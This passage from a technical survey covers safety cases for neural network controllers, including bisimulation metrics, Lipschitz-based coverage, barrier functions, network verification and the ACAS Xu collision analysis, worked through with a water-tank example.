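| Bisimulation metric, γ = 0.99 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Bisimulation metric, γ = 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The original metric takes the maximum over all actions, including those the controller would never choose. Le Lan and colleagues call it conservative, because it separates any two states from which some sequence of actions would lead to different results. The fixed-controller version suits a safety case better, but engineers must recalculate it after every retraining.

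Both versions require a lot of computation. The number of operations in the general method grows with the fifth power of the number of states, reaching about 10²⁰ for the tank's grid of 10,201 points. Without noise, the Wasserstein term is the distance between the two next states, so a round takes only about 10⁸ operations.

Like the distance between trajectories, the bisimulation metric requires a model of what happens from x′. It can still reduce the number of physical tests needed. If the fidelity subclaim holds, engineers can calculate the distances in a simulator and use them to decide how far from the tested state a result from the real tank still applies.

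### Learned representations and classes

For continuous or very large state spaces, *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) explains, fast approximations are necessary in practice. One approach trains a second network φ to turn each state into a short list of numbers, and measures distance between the lists:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual training target, the average squared difference between this distance and the bisimulation distance over pairs of states. A low average is weak support for a safety claim. If the learned distance is off by a full unit for one pair in 10,000, that adds only 0.0001 to the average, and the two states in that pair may be the ones on either side of the faulty band.

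The whole representation can also fail during training. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports remedies for two such failures, "explosion", in which the representation grows without limit, and "collapse", in which different states end up at nearly the same point. Collapse is a particular worry with safety costs, which are zero almost everywhere. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the conventional metric used as the training target cannot represent some distinctive situations and relies on weights that someone has to choose in advance.

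Another option is to sort states into classes, with distance 0 between states in the same class and 1 between states in different classes. Exact classes, whose members have identical rewards and equivalent next states, are safe but rarely useful. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that the smallest difference in reward puts two otherwise equivalent states in different classes.

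Looser classes allow differences of up to some η between their states, and Le Lan and colleagues show that such classes lose the guarantee of continuity. A safety case can still use them if η is a proven limit on the difference in margin, because a verified margin above η at one state then covers the whole class. Often nobody has proved such a limit. The Markov model of the delivery vehicle, for instance, grouped situations without regard to the distance from the goal.

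Known structure can also justify transfer to states far from the observed ones. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies controllers that minimise a quadratic cost in a linear system. Any model consistent with the observed actions predicts the expert's next action exactly throughout the affine hull of the observed states. With two state variables, three observed states that do not lie on a line are enough to predict the action anywhere in the plane. A neural network lacks this structure, and predicting an action correctly does not show that the action is safe.

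### Comparing two systems

The measures so far compare two states of one system. A safety case also has to compare a simulator with a plant, or a clean tank with a blocked one. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the recursion to a state x in one decision process and a state x′ in another:

d₁₂(x, x′) = max over actions a of { |R₁(x, a) − R₂(x′, a)| + γ W(P₁, P₂; d₁₂) }

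R₁ and R₂ are the two rewards, and P₁ and P₂ are the distributions of the next state after action a. Tao and colleagues prove several bounds:

- The best achievable values of x and x′ differ by at most d₁₂(x, x′). For a fixed policy, the corresponding distance limits the difference between that policy's values in the two systems.
- Distances obey a triangle inequality across systems, so engineers can add the gap between a rough and a detailed simulator to the gap between the detailed simulator and the plant.
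- If a policy moves from the first system to the second, its shortfall from the best possible value there is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between matched states, plus (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times its largest shortfall in the first system.
- If representative states at most σ away replace the others, the best achievable values change by at most σ/(1 − γ), half the earlier bound.

The fixed-policy version is the right one for safety because, with costs in place of rewards, it bounds how much worse the same controller can do in the plant than in the simulator.

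Someone still has to estimate the plant's transition probabilities. Tao and colleagues prove a formula for a sufficient number of samples per state and action, which gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ for 121 states, γ = 0.99, costs up to 1, an error of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence. Guaranteeing all the estimates at once with that confidence would take even more samples, because the derivation applies the confidence level to each probability separately.

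Tao and colleagues acknowledge that most of their bounds become infinite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. A safety engineer wants γ close to 1 so that late failures count, but at γ = 0.99 the first factor in the policy-transfer bound is already 200.

The metric looks more practical as a way of ranking simulators. In a follow-up, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) allowed the two systems to have different actions and tried the metric on a real wireless network with three users. They built hundreds of candidate simulators from operating data, trained a controller in each and ran the controllers on the network. The worst loss of throughput rose roughly in line with the metric. A simpler measure that compared only single steps predicted the loss less well. The experiment measured throughput, so it is only indirectly relevant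 to rare accidents.

### Local generalization and asking for help

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use similarity for a different purpose. Their agent learns while it operates, in a setting where some mistakes are irreparable. At any step it can ask a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step after action a in state s, and let π_m be the mentor's policy. The "local generalization" assumption is:

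|μ(s, π_m(s)) − μ(s, π_m(s′))| ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

If the controller takes in s the action that the mentor would take in s′, the resulting loss is at most L times the distance from s to s′.

Both terms describe the same state s, and only the action differs. Smoothness of the system, by contrast, fixes the action and changes the state:

|μ(s, a) − μ(s′, a)| ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose the tank's mentor always opens the valve fully. The borrowed action is then always the right one, and local generalization holds with L = 0, even if the danger rises abruptly from one state to the next or a blocked outlet makes an overflow certain. Conversely, a smooth system can violate local generalization if the mentor switches from a good action to a bad one.

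Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that smoothness implies local generalization with constant 2L if the mentor always picks the best action. By smoothness, any action's payoff differs between s and s′ by at most L times the distance between them. In s′, the mentor's action for s′ is at least as good as the mentor's action for s. Applying the smoothness bound to both actions shows that, in s, the mentor's action for s′ is worse than the mentor's action for s by at most 2L times the distance.

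The 2025 algorithm starts from a learner that would do well if every mistake could be repaired. When the learner proposes an action, the algorithm considers the earlier states where it asked the mentor for help because the state was unfamiliar, and the mentor chose that action. If the distance from the current state to the nearest of these exceeds a threshold, the algorithm asks for help again. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random so that the learner improves.

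The main theorem covers a run of T steps with n state variables. As T grows, the average reward per step that the agent loses relative to the mentor tends to zero. The number of requests grows no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so requests per step also tend to zero. The agent needs to know a family of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with an unsafe mentor may be just as unsafe.

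The number of requests depends heavily on n. Ignoring constant factors, an agent with the tank's two variables makes 100,000 requests in a million steps, or one every ten steps. With the delivery vehicle's 22 coordinates, it would make requests at about three steps in four over the same period, and the rate would not fall to one in ten until 10⁴⁶ steps. According to the paper, the algorithm is not ready for practical use and needs perfect distances between states.

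Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The 2024 paper proves that without local generalization, any agent whose rate of asking the mentor for help tends to zero can face a case where catastrophe is almost certain. In the proof, one narrow section of the state space needs a different action, and the agent makes too few requests to find it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing in unfamiliar states, but its bound still worsens exponentially with the number of variables.

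Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption with an example from medicine. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, they argue, a better description of the state would put the two spots far apart. This argument is reasonable as mathematics, since the theorem only needs a suitable description to exist. But anyone making a safety case has to specify which description they use and show that the assumption holds for it.

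### A procedure for choosing and testing a measure

For most plants, scaled physical variables are the sensible starting point, because engineers can use them to calculate the distance to a state in which they have never run the plant. The following procedure uses the tank's simulator.

1. Fix the quantity to protect before looking at any results. For the tank, it is the margin over 100 steps.
2. List every variable that could change the margin. Include those that someone can measure, and write the rest into the claim as conditions, such as a clean outlet.
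3. Scale each variable by its effect on the margin. From a range of starts, change one variable slightly and record how fast the margin changes. If the largest rates are 1 for level and 3 for feed rate, use d = |difference in level| + 3 × |difference in feed rate|. The measure then predicts that two margins differ by at most d.
4. Freeze the measure and run new starts that played no part in setting the scales. For each one, find the nearest verified start, subtract d from its margin, and check that the new margin is no lower than the result.
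5. Search for switching points. Look for places where a tiny change in input moves the network's output sharply, and run a start on each side.
6. If any start fails, change the measure, the controller or the domain, and repeat the test with fresh starts.

Step 4 adapts an experiment by Le Lan and colleagues, who hid some of the states in 100 randomly generated decision processes and predicted each hidden state's value from its nearest visible neighbour. Exact classes did badly because most states were alone in their class. Le Lan and colleagues reported average errors, but a safety case should be based on the worst error. The measure in step 3 predicts from the reference start that the overflow start has a margin of at least 0.94, but its true margin is 0. One such error is enough to refute the measure for that part of the domain.

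Step 5 matters because random starts can miss a narrow band, just as they can miss a small patch of overflows. For the tank, a plot of the valve opening would reveal the band. With many inputs, the search needs an optimiser, which may not find every band either.

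## Extending safety from tested states to their neighbours

One clean run is evidence about a whole neighbourhood of starting states, provided engineers know how fast the safety margin can change. That rate is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, written K above and L from here on, as in most of the control literature. If a tested start x has margin m(x), the margin at any other start x′ is at least m(x) − L × d(x, x′), which is above zero whenever

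d(x, x′) < m(x) / L

Every start less than m(x)/L away from x is safe. The result requires no knowledge of the controller beyond L, so if the L used is too low, the radius m(x)/L is too large and the neighbourhood may include starts that overflow.

A value of L is valid only for the distance measure that engineers used to find it. In this section, the distance between two states of the tank is the larger of the differences in level and feed rate, so the states within 0.05 of a starting state form a square with sides of 0.1. With n variables, a constant calculated for straight-line distance can be too low for the measure used here by a factor of up to √n, which is 1.4 for the tank and 3.2 for a system with ten variables.

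### Covering the whole domain

To clear a whole domain, the neighbourhoods must leave no gaps. Let the covering radius ρ be the greatest distance from any start in the domain to the nearest tested one. If m_min is the smallest margin found in the tests, every start in the domain is safe when

m_min > L × ρ

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this condition. To guarantee that a function of the state never exceeds zero, it is enough that its largest sampled value plus L times the covering radius is at most zero.

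Suppose L is 4 for the tank and the smallest margin in the tests is just over 0.2. The radius is then 0.05. Engineers can divide the square of starting states into a 10 × 10 grid of cells with sides of 0.1 and run the tank once from the centre of each, which takes 100 tests.

A domain's covering number is the smallest number of neighbourhoods of a given radius needed to cover it. When each of n variables runs from 0 to 1 and the radius is m / L, the covering number is (L / 2m)ⁿ, with L / 2m rounded up to a whole number. With a radius of 0.05, covering the domain takes a million tests for six variables and ten billion for ten. At a thousand simulated runs per second, the tests would take 17 minutes for six variables and nearly four months for ten.

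Random starts cover the domain less efficiently. If the square is divided into 400 cells with sides of 0.05 and every cell contains a tested start, no state is more than 0.05 from a test. About 3,600 random starts will put at least one in every cell with 95 per cent probability. As Samari and colleagues explain, the conclusion still applies to every state in the domain, but it holds only with a stated confidence, because the random draw may have missed part of the domain.

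Engineers can run fewer tests where margins are large. With L = 4, a test with a margin above 1.0 shows that every start in the surrounding square with sides of 0.5 is safe. Engineers can therefore begin with one test in each quarter of the domain and subdivide only the quarters where the margin is too small.

A system is monotone if trajectories that begin in a certain order stay in that order. In a monotone tank, starting with more water and a higher feed rate can never lead to a lower level later, so the run from level 1 and feed rate 1 has the highest peak. Testing that run replaces all hundred tests and requires no value for L. The classical controller from the first section makes the tank monotone if outflow is proportional to valve opening, but a trained network may not. The faulty network in the last section overflowed the tank at a feed rate of 0.58 but not at 0.60, so anyone relying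 on monotonicity would have to prove it first.

### How L grows with time

The value L = 4 was assumed, but engineers can derive a value from λ, the largest factor by which one step of the closed loop can stretch the distance between two states. After t steps, two runs that began a distance d apart are at most λᵗ × d apart. Their peak levels can differ by no more than the largest gap between the runs, so over 100 steps L is at most λ¹⁰⁰ if λ is above 1, and at most 1 otherwise.

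For a margin of 0.2 and a run of 100 steps, this gives:

| Stretch per step, λ | L | Radius | Tests, 2 variables | Tests, 6 variables | Tests, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 | 0.2 | 9 | 729 | 59,049 |
| 1.0139 | 4 | 0.05 | 100 | 1 million | 10 billion |
| 1.05 | 131 | 0.0015 | about 108,000 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10²⁵ |

If no step stretches distances, nine tests of the tank are enough for a run of any length. A stretch of 5 per cent per step raises the number to about 108,000 for a run of 100 steps and nearly two billion for a run of 200.

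Errors in the simulator grow in the same way. If the simulator is wrong by at most e at each step, its error after t steps is at most

e × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ⁻¹)

With e = 0.0001, this comes to 0.01 after 100 steps when λ is 1, but 0.26 when λ is 1.05, which is more than the margin of 0.2.

The method is therefore usable only if the closed loop is stable, in the sense that runs from neighbouring starting states do not drift far apart along the way. This differs slightly from how engineers often use the term, which is to describe a system that returns to its target.

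A common formula for λ hides this property even when the system has it. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use the bound

λ ≤ L_f × (1 + L_π)

where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the plant, with state and action as its inputs, and L_π is that of the controller. Take the tank under the classical controller, with the valve partly open:

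next level = level + 0.02 × (feed rate − 1.2 × opening)

The opening rises by 2 for each unit of level. If the level in one run is 0.01 higher than in another, the extra outflow reduces the gap to 0.00952 one step later. A difference of 0.01 in feed rate adds only 0.0002 to the gap, and the difference in feed rate stays the same. So λ is exactly 1. But the formula gives L_f = 1 + 0.02 + 0.024 = 1.044 and L_π = 2, so its bound on λ is 3.13. The 100th power of that bound is about 4 × 10⁴⁹.

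The formula overestimates L by so much because it adds the worst effect of the action to the worst effect of the state, although in this tank the action counteracts the difference in level. It can never give a value below L_f, however well the controller stabilises the plant. Getting a usable L over a long run requires analysing the controller and plant together as one function.

### Barrier functions

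Another way to avoid the compounding is to argue about one step at a time. Let F(x) be the state that follows x in the closed loop. A barrier function B gives each state a number such that:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

A run that starts in the set of states where B is at most zero can never leave that set, and the set contains no unsafe state. The run therefore stays safe for all time, and this guarantee involves no power of λ.

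For the tank under the classical controller, B(x) = level − 1 is enough. Above level 0.75 the valve is fully open and drains 1.2, more than the highest permitted feed rate of 1, so the level falls. Below 0.75 the level can rise by at most 0.02 in one step. Therefore no step can raise the level from 1 or below to above 1.

Barrier functions are seldom this easy to find, and researchers now often train B as a neural network. Samari and colleagues point out that failing to find a valid B for a nonlinear system does not show that the system is unsafe.

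Many authors replace the third condition with a stricter one:

B(F(x)) ≤ (1 − α) × B(x), with α between 0 and 1

B is zero or negative inside the safe set, so the right-hand side is too, and the third condition follows. When α is below 1, the stricter version also limits how quickly the state can approach the edge of the set.

### Why checking samples can be enough

The conditions refer to infinitely many states, but engineers can evaluate them only at samples. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) prove when samples are enough for the one-step condition. Formal verifiers, such as the one in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), instead bound the functions over whole regions.

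Let L_B be the Lipschitz constant of B. The samples form an ε-net, which means that every state in the safe set lies within ε of a sample. At each sample s, engineers check a slightly stricter condition, with some extra slack δ:

B(F(s)) ≤ (1 − α) × B(s) − δ

In its simplest form, the proof runs as follows.

1. Take any state x in the safe set, and a sample s within ε of it.
2. One step later, the two states are at most λε apart.
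3. The values of B at those next states differ by at most L_B × λε, so B(F(x)) ≤ B(F(s)) + L_B λε.
4. Suppose that B(s) ≤ −b for the samples in this part of the set, where b is zero or more. By the check at s, B(F(s)) ≤ −(1 − α)b − δ.
5. Combining the last two steps, B(F(x)) ≤ 0 as long as

ε ≤ (δ + (1 − α)b) / (L_B λ)

This is again the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, but for one step instead of a hundred. Deep inside the safe set b is large, so samples can be further apart there than near the edge, and fewer are needed.

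Mulagaleti and Del Prete use this by cutting the safe set into layers according to the value of B and giving each layer its own spacing. In their example, a system with two state variables must stay inside a circle and out of a smaller disc at its centre. With a single spacing, the check needed 2.1 to 2.8 million samples, depending on how strict a version of the condition they verified. With 11 to 32 layers, it needed 110,000 to 270,000 samples and took 6 to 15 seconds on a laptop.

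Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimated λ for this system at 1.43. Compounded over 100 steps, or ten seconds of operation, it would give a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁵, far beyond what any set of test runs could cover. The one-step argument uses 1.43 only once. However, it depends on that value being high enough, and they estimated it from sampled pairs of states, which can only give a lower bound. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

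Engineers may want to learn B from recordings of safe operation. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) does this for lane keeping in the CARLA driving simulator, where the "expert" was a conventional controller that knew the full state. The proof sets separate limits on the spacing of the samples for states labelled safe, for states labelled unsafe and for the one-step condition. Each limit is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant.

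If a safe sample must score at least 0.05 on one side of zero and an unsafe sample at least 0.05 on the other, B has to change by at least 0.1 between them. The closer the samples are, the steeper B must be, and a steeper B requires a finer net. Lindemann and colleagues therefore do not require the safe score in a strip near the edge. For a Lipschitz constant of 1, the strip would be 0.1 wide. This makes B smoother but the certified set smaller. Lindemann and colleagues also acknowledge that it may not be possible in practice to meet all the conditions, in which case the proof does not apply to the learned function.

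### From a safe starting policy to a trusted domain

Researchers have used the same reasoning to limit the risk while a controller learns. An early example, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, much like the energy of a pendulum. If v falls at every step from every state in a region bounded by one value of v, every run that starts in that region ends at the target.

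They check the fall on a grid whose covering radius is τ, and require v to drop by more than L_Δ × τ at each grid point, where

L_Δ = L_v L_f (1 + L_π) + L_v

The first term bounds how much v after the step can differ between a state and its grid point, and the second does the same for v before the step. Close to the target, v is smaller than the required drop, so the check cannot succeed. The method relies instead on an initial policy already known to be stable there.

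The other assumptions are also substantial. The dynamics and the policy must have known Lipschitz constants, someone must supply v, and the statistical model of the plant must have error bars that contain the true dynamics everywhere with a chosen probability. If all the assumptions hold, the calculated region lies inside the true one with at least that probability, and the controller can gather data and enlarge the region without leaving it. In the experiment, a neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall. Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort (2022), in *Safety-Aware Learning-Based Control of Systems with Uncertainty Dependent Constraints*, later extended the grid argument to a safe set that depends on the unknown part of the dynamics, but worked it out for only one state variable.

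Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply the Lipschitz constant to the error of a learned model. Let f be the real plant and g the model. At any point within a distance b of a training point, the error is at most

ε = L_(f−g) × b + e

where e is the largest error at the training points. In their one-dimensional illustration, L_(f−g) is 0.19, b is 0.36 and e is 0.12, so the model is wrong by at most 0.19 throughout the domain. This is often an easier constant to work with, because a good model follows the steep parts of the plant and leaves an error that varies slowly.

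The trusted domain is the region where this bound holds. The planner chooses routes that stay at least ε inside the domain's edge, so that the real system stays inside too. Knuth and colleagues assume a deterministic plant and a learned model with at least as many controls as state variables, in which the controls enter linearly. They planned motions for a six-dimensional quadrotor model and a seven-joint robot arm. When a planner used the same learned models but ignored the error bound, the system could stray from the plan and become unsafe.

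Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, address the harder problem of reaching a target safely against the worst disturbance within a known limit. The sign of the usual value function for this problem shows whether the system can succeed from a given state, but its value can jump between neighbouring states even when each step of the system is smooth. In their one-variable example, the system eventually reaches the target from a start just below 0.5 but never from 0.5 itself, and no finite L can bound the resulting jump in value.

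Li and colleagues remove the jump by discounting later margins by a factor γ per step. They prove that the new value function is Lipschitz continuous if γ × L_f is below 1, with a constant no larger than those of the safety limits and the target. Its sign still classifies states correctly, but long runs remain hard to certify. If each of the tank's steps stretched differences by a factor of 1.05, γ would have to be below 0.952, and a margin of 0.2 at step 100 would count for less than 0.0015. Dividing that by an L of 1 gives the same tiny radius as before.

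Their certificates therefore use a further check as well as the smooth value function. One method uses the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to check that every state in a set reaches the target safely, and another checks this by solving an optimisation problem. Both can run during operation, for the states around the current one. In a hardware test with 12 state variables, a small drone overtook another whose acceleration was uncertain by up to 0.1 metres per second squared. The second test simulated a highway manoeuvre with 10 variables.

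Work since 2025 has mostly tried to relax the assumptions of earlier methods. Prajapat and colleagues point out that several safe learning methods need to reset the system during learning, which is often impossible with a real plant. They instead learn from a single continuing run, and prove that the model becomes accurate enough in finite time while the system stays safe with high probability. They still need a known bound on how complicated the dynamics can be. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) needs no plant model, and uses recorded single steps and a known L to draw conclusions about nearby states.

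The growth in the number of variables is harder to avoid. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) builds a certificate for each subsystem of a large network and combines them, so that no sample has to cover all the variables at once. This suits plants made of many small, loosely connected units, but helps little with a single aircraft whose variables all affect one another. Samari and colleagues consider both random and grid sampling suitable mainly for simulators, because each sample requires restarting the system from a chosen state.

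### Where the value of L comes from

Most of these proofs assume that L is known. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) defends this assumption as more intuitive than the alternatives, which is fair, since an engineer can at least discuss how fast a tank's level responds to a valve. But Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, object that the constants and sufficiently dense samples are both hard to obtain in practice. They instead train controllers to keep any safety violation within a calculated limit.

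If the plant's equations are available, engineers can derive L on paper. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) makes this easier by using networks whose Lipschitz constants the designer fixes in advance. The quantity to verify there is the rate at which the Lyapunov function changes as the system moves, which is its slope multiplied by the system's velocity. The main part of the bound is

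(curvature of v) × (top speed) + (slope of v) × (effect of state + slope of policy × effect of action)

with every term at its largest possible value and further terms for disturbances. The result is a true upper bound if the equations are right. It also shares the weakness of the composition formula for the tank, because it combines worst cases that may never occur together.

Engineers can calculate an upper bound on a trained network's Lipschitz constant from its weights. The norm of each weight matrix measures the most that layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and common activation functions never stretch differences, so the product of the norms is a bound for the whole network. This bound can be very loose. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units that compute the same value, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, so the true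 constant is 0, but if all the weights are 1 or −1, the product of the norms is 2.

Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Lindemann and colleagues recommend a method based on semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation. This method takes account of how units interact and gives a much tighter bound. Knuth and colleagues found that a tight method of this kind could not handle networks as large as theirs. Such calculations also cover only the network, but the margin depends on the plant as well.

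The remaining option is to estimate L from data. The simplest way is to sample many pairs of states and take the largest slope, which is the difference in output divided by the distance between the states. No pair can have a slope above the true L, so the estimate is never too high and usually too low.

In the faulty tank, the largest slope found by sampling pairs of states can be far below L. For starts at level 0.5, the margin changes by 1.0 at the edges of the faulty band. If that change happens over a feed-rate difference of 0.001, L is at least 1,000. A pair has a slope that steep only if its two states lie very close together on opposite sides of an edge. The largest slope would typically be about 14 among a thousand random pairs, and only about 150 among a million.

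Knuth and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the limit that the largest slopes approach. They draw many batches of pairs, record the largest slope in each batch and fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima. If a goodness-of-fit test does not reject the distribution, they estimate L as its upper end plus a margin for the uncertainty of the fit. They set the margin so that the estimate is at least the true L with a chosen probability.

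The probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches, and passing the test does not prove that the distribution is right. Planning needs three such constants. If each estimate has a 95 per cent probability of being high enough and the three are independent, the probability that all three are high enough is about 86 per cent. If a fault is so narrow that no sampled pair touches it, it does not affect the fit.

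Local estimates can miss a fault in the same way, on a smaller scale. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a filter that runs during operation and limits how far the next state can be from the next state of the nearest certified neighbour. At every step, the filter re-estimates the Lipschitz constants by changing each state variable very slightly. In the faulty tank, a small change around a feed rate of 0.60 would show a gentle slope, although the edge of the faulty band is only 0.01 away. The paper leaves constants that hold everywhere to future work.

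A bound calculated from the weights always accounts for that edge. Just above the band, the valve must be half open to hold the level. The network shuts it over a change of 0.001 in feed rate, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 500, and any valid upper bound is at least as large. It therefore makes sense to calculate the constant for a learned controller and to use sampling only for the plant, where engineers often have physical reasons to expect gradual changes.

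## Proving safety for whole regions of states

Sampling feed rates between 0.5 and 0.6 can miss the tank's faulty band. A calculation that covers every rate in that range at once includes the band, so it will fail to prove the tank safe from all those starts. When such a proof succeeds for a region, the starts inside it need no transfer claim. The subclaims about similarity and coverage then matter only for the parts of the domain that the proof leaves out, while fidelity, containment and detection matter as much as before.

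An open-loop property concerns a single execution of the network, for example, that every input in a given box produces an output in a given range. A closed-loop property concerns how the controller and the plant behave together over time. The tank's top claim is a closed-loop property, as is nearly every claim that matters to the people near the plant.

### Bounding a network's output over a box

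A verifier of open-loop properties takes a box of inputs and calculates bounds on the output. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. In the network from the last section, two hidden units compute the same value and the output subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. But if both units range from 0.4 to 0.6, interval arithmetic puts the output between −0.2 and 0.2, because it doesn't track that the two units are always equal.

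Linear bound propagation preserves that fact by enclosing each unit between two linear functions of the network's inputs. In the example, the functions cancel, giving exactly 0. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero. If its input has the same sign throughout the box, the unit is linear there and the bound is exact. If the sign changes, the unit's output bends at zero, and the gap between the enclosing lines makes the bound somewhat loose.

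When the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier divides it, a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Calculate limits on the output for the whole box.
2. If the limits satisfy the property, it is proved. If some input in the box violates it, that input is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise cut the box in two, or treat the positive and negative cases of one unit separately, and repeat for each part.

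If k units are undecided, there can be 2^k cases to check, and halving a box along each of n inputs produces 2^n smaller boxes. Exact verification of networks with such units is NP-complete, and no known exact method avoids a steep growth in running time in the worst case.

An annual competition tests tools that attempt such proofs. In the 2026 round, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and the largest network had 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Teams have little room to tune their tools to the final tests. In the previous round, they had to choose their settings before the organisers published those tests (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

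The network with 138 million parameters is an image classifier, and the property concerns small changes to one picture. A controller needs a property that holds over its whole domain. The competition's problems of that kind check safety certificates for control tasks. They have two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The second-place tool, built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108 problems without any such errors. Another tool reports a property as proved when an extensive search has found no violation, which is not a proof. A safety case that relies on a verifier therefore needs evidence that the verifier's answers are correct, such as agreement between two independent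 tools. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Verified advice and unsafe flights

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed a large table of advice, then compressed it by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 units. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height.

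Researchers proved many open-loop properties of an early prototype of these networks. One is that the network will command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This property doesn't prove safety, because the turn may come too late or the next command, one second later, may undo it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop. They made the assumptions as favourable as possible: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They then worked backwards from the collisions:

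1. Round position, speed and heading to a grid before they enter the network, so that it can receive only finitely many inputs.
2. Divide all the near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, into cells. The coarsest grid gave 1,267,200 of them.
3. For each cell, calculate exactly which states could have led there one second earlier under a given command.
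4. Run the network on every rounded state in that set, and keep the states in which it would have given that command.
5. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.

The method only needs to run the network, so the network's size has little effect on the amount of computation. That depends mainly on the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of variables, as on any grid.

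Within a minute, the search found encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision. The near collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original system without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder approaching from behind when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. These failures are hard to attribute to the model because its assumptions favored the system.

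Random testing would have made the problem look far less serious. Of 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically, about seven ended in a near mid-air collision, and in none of those was the protected aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. The backward search found a near mid-air collision with the protected aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

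A few seconds before another of the collisions, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction. The geometry had barely changed, but one of the network's inputs had jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. A similarity measure that used the raw bearing would also place two nearly identical encounters far apart.

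Restricting the protected aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second did produce a proof, with the method clearing all 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the version of the controller that rounds its inputs, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to fly that version. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks, because they would cross it in less than half a second. Enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks would close this gap but make the proof harder.

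### Checking only the critical states

Safety is easier to prove if most states cannot lead to failure. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 16 units, for a simplified encounter in a vertical plane. An intruder tries to hit the aircraft, which can accelerate up or down slightly harder than the intruder can.

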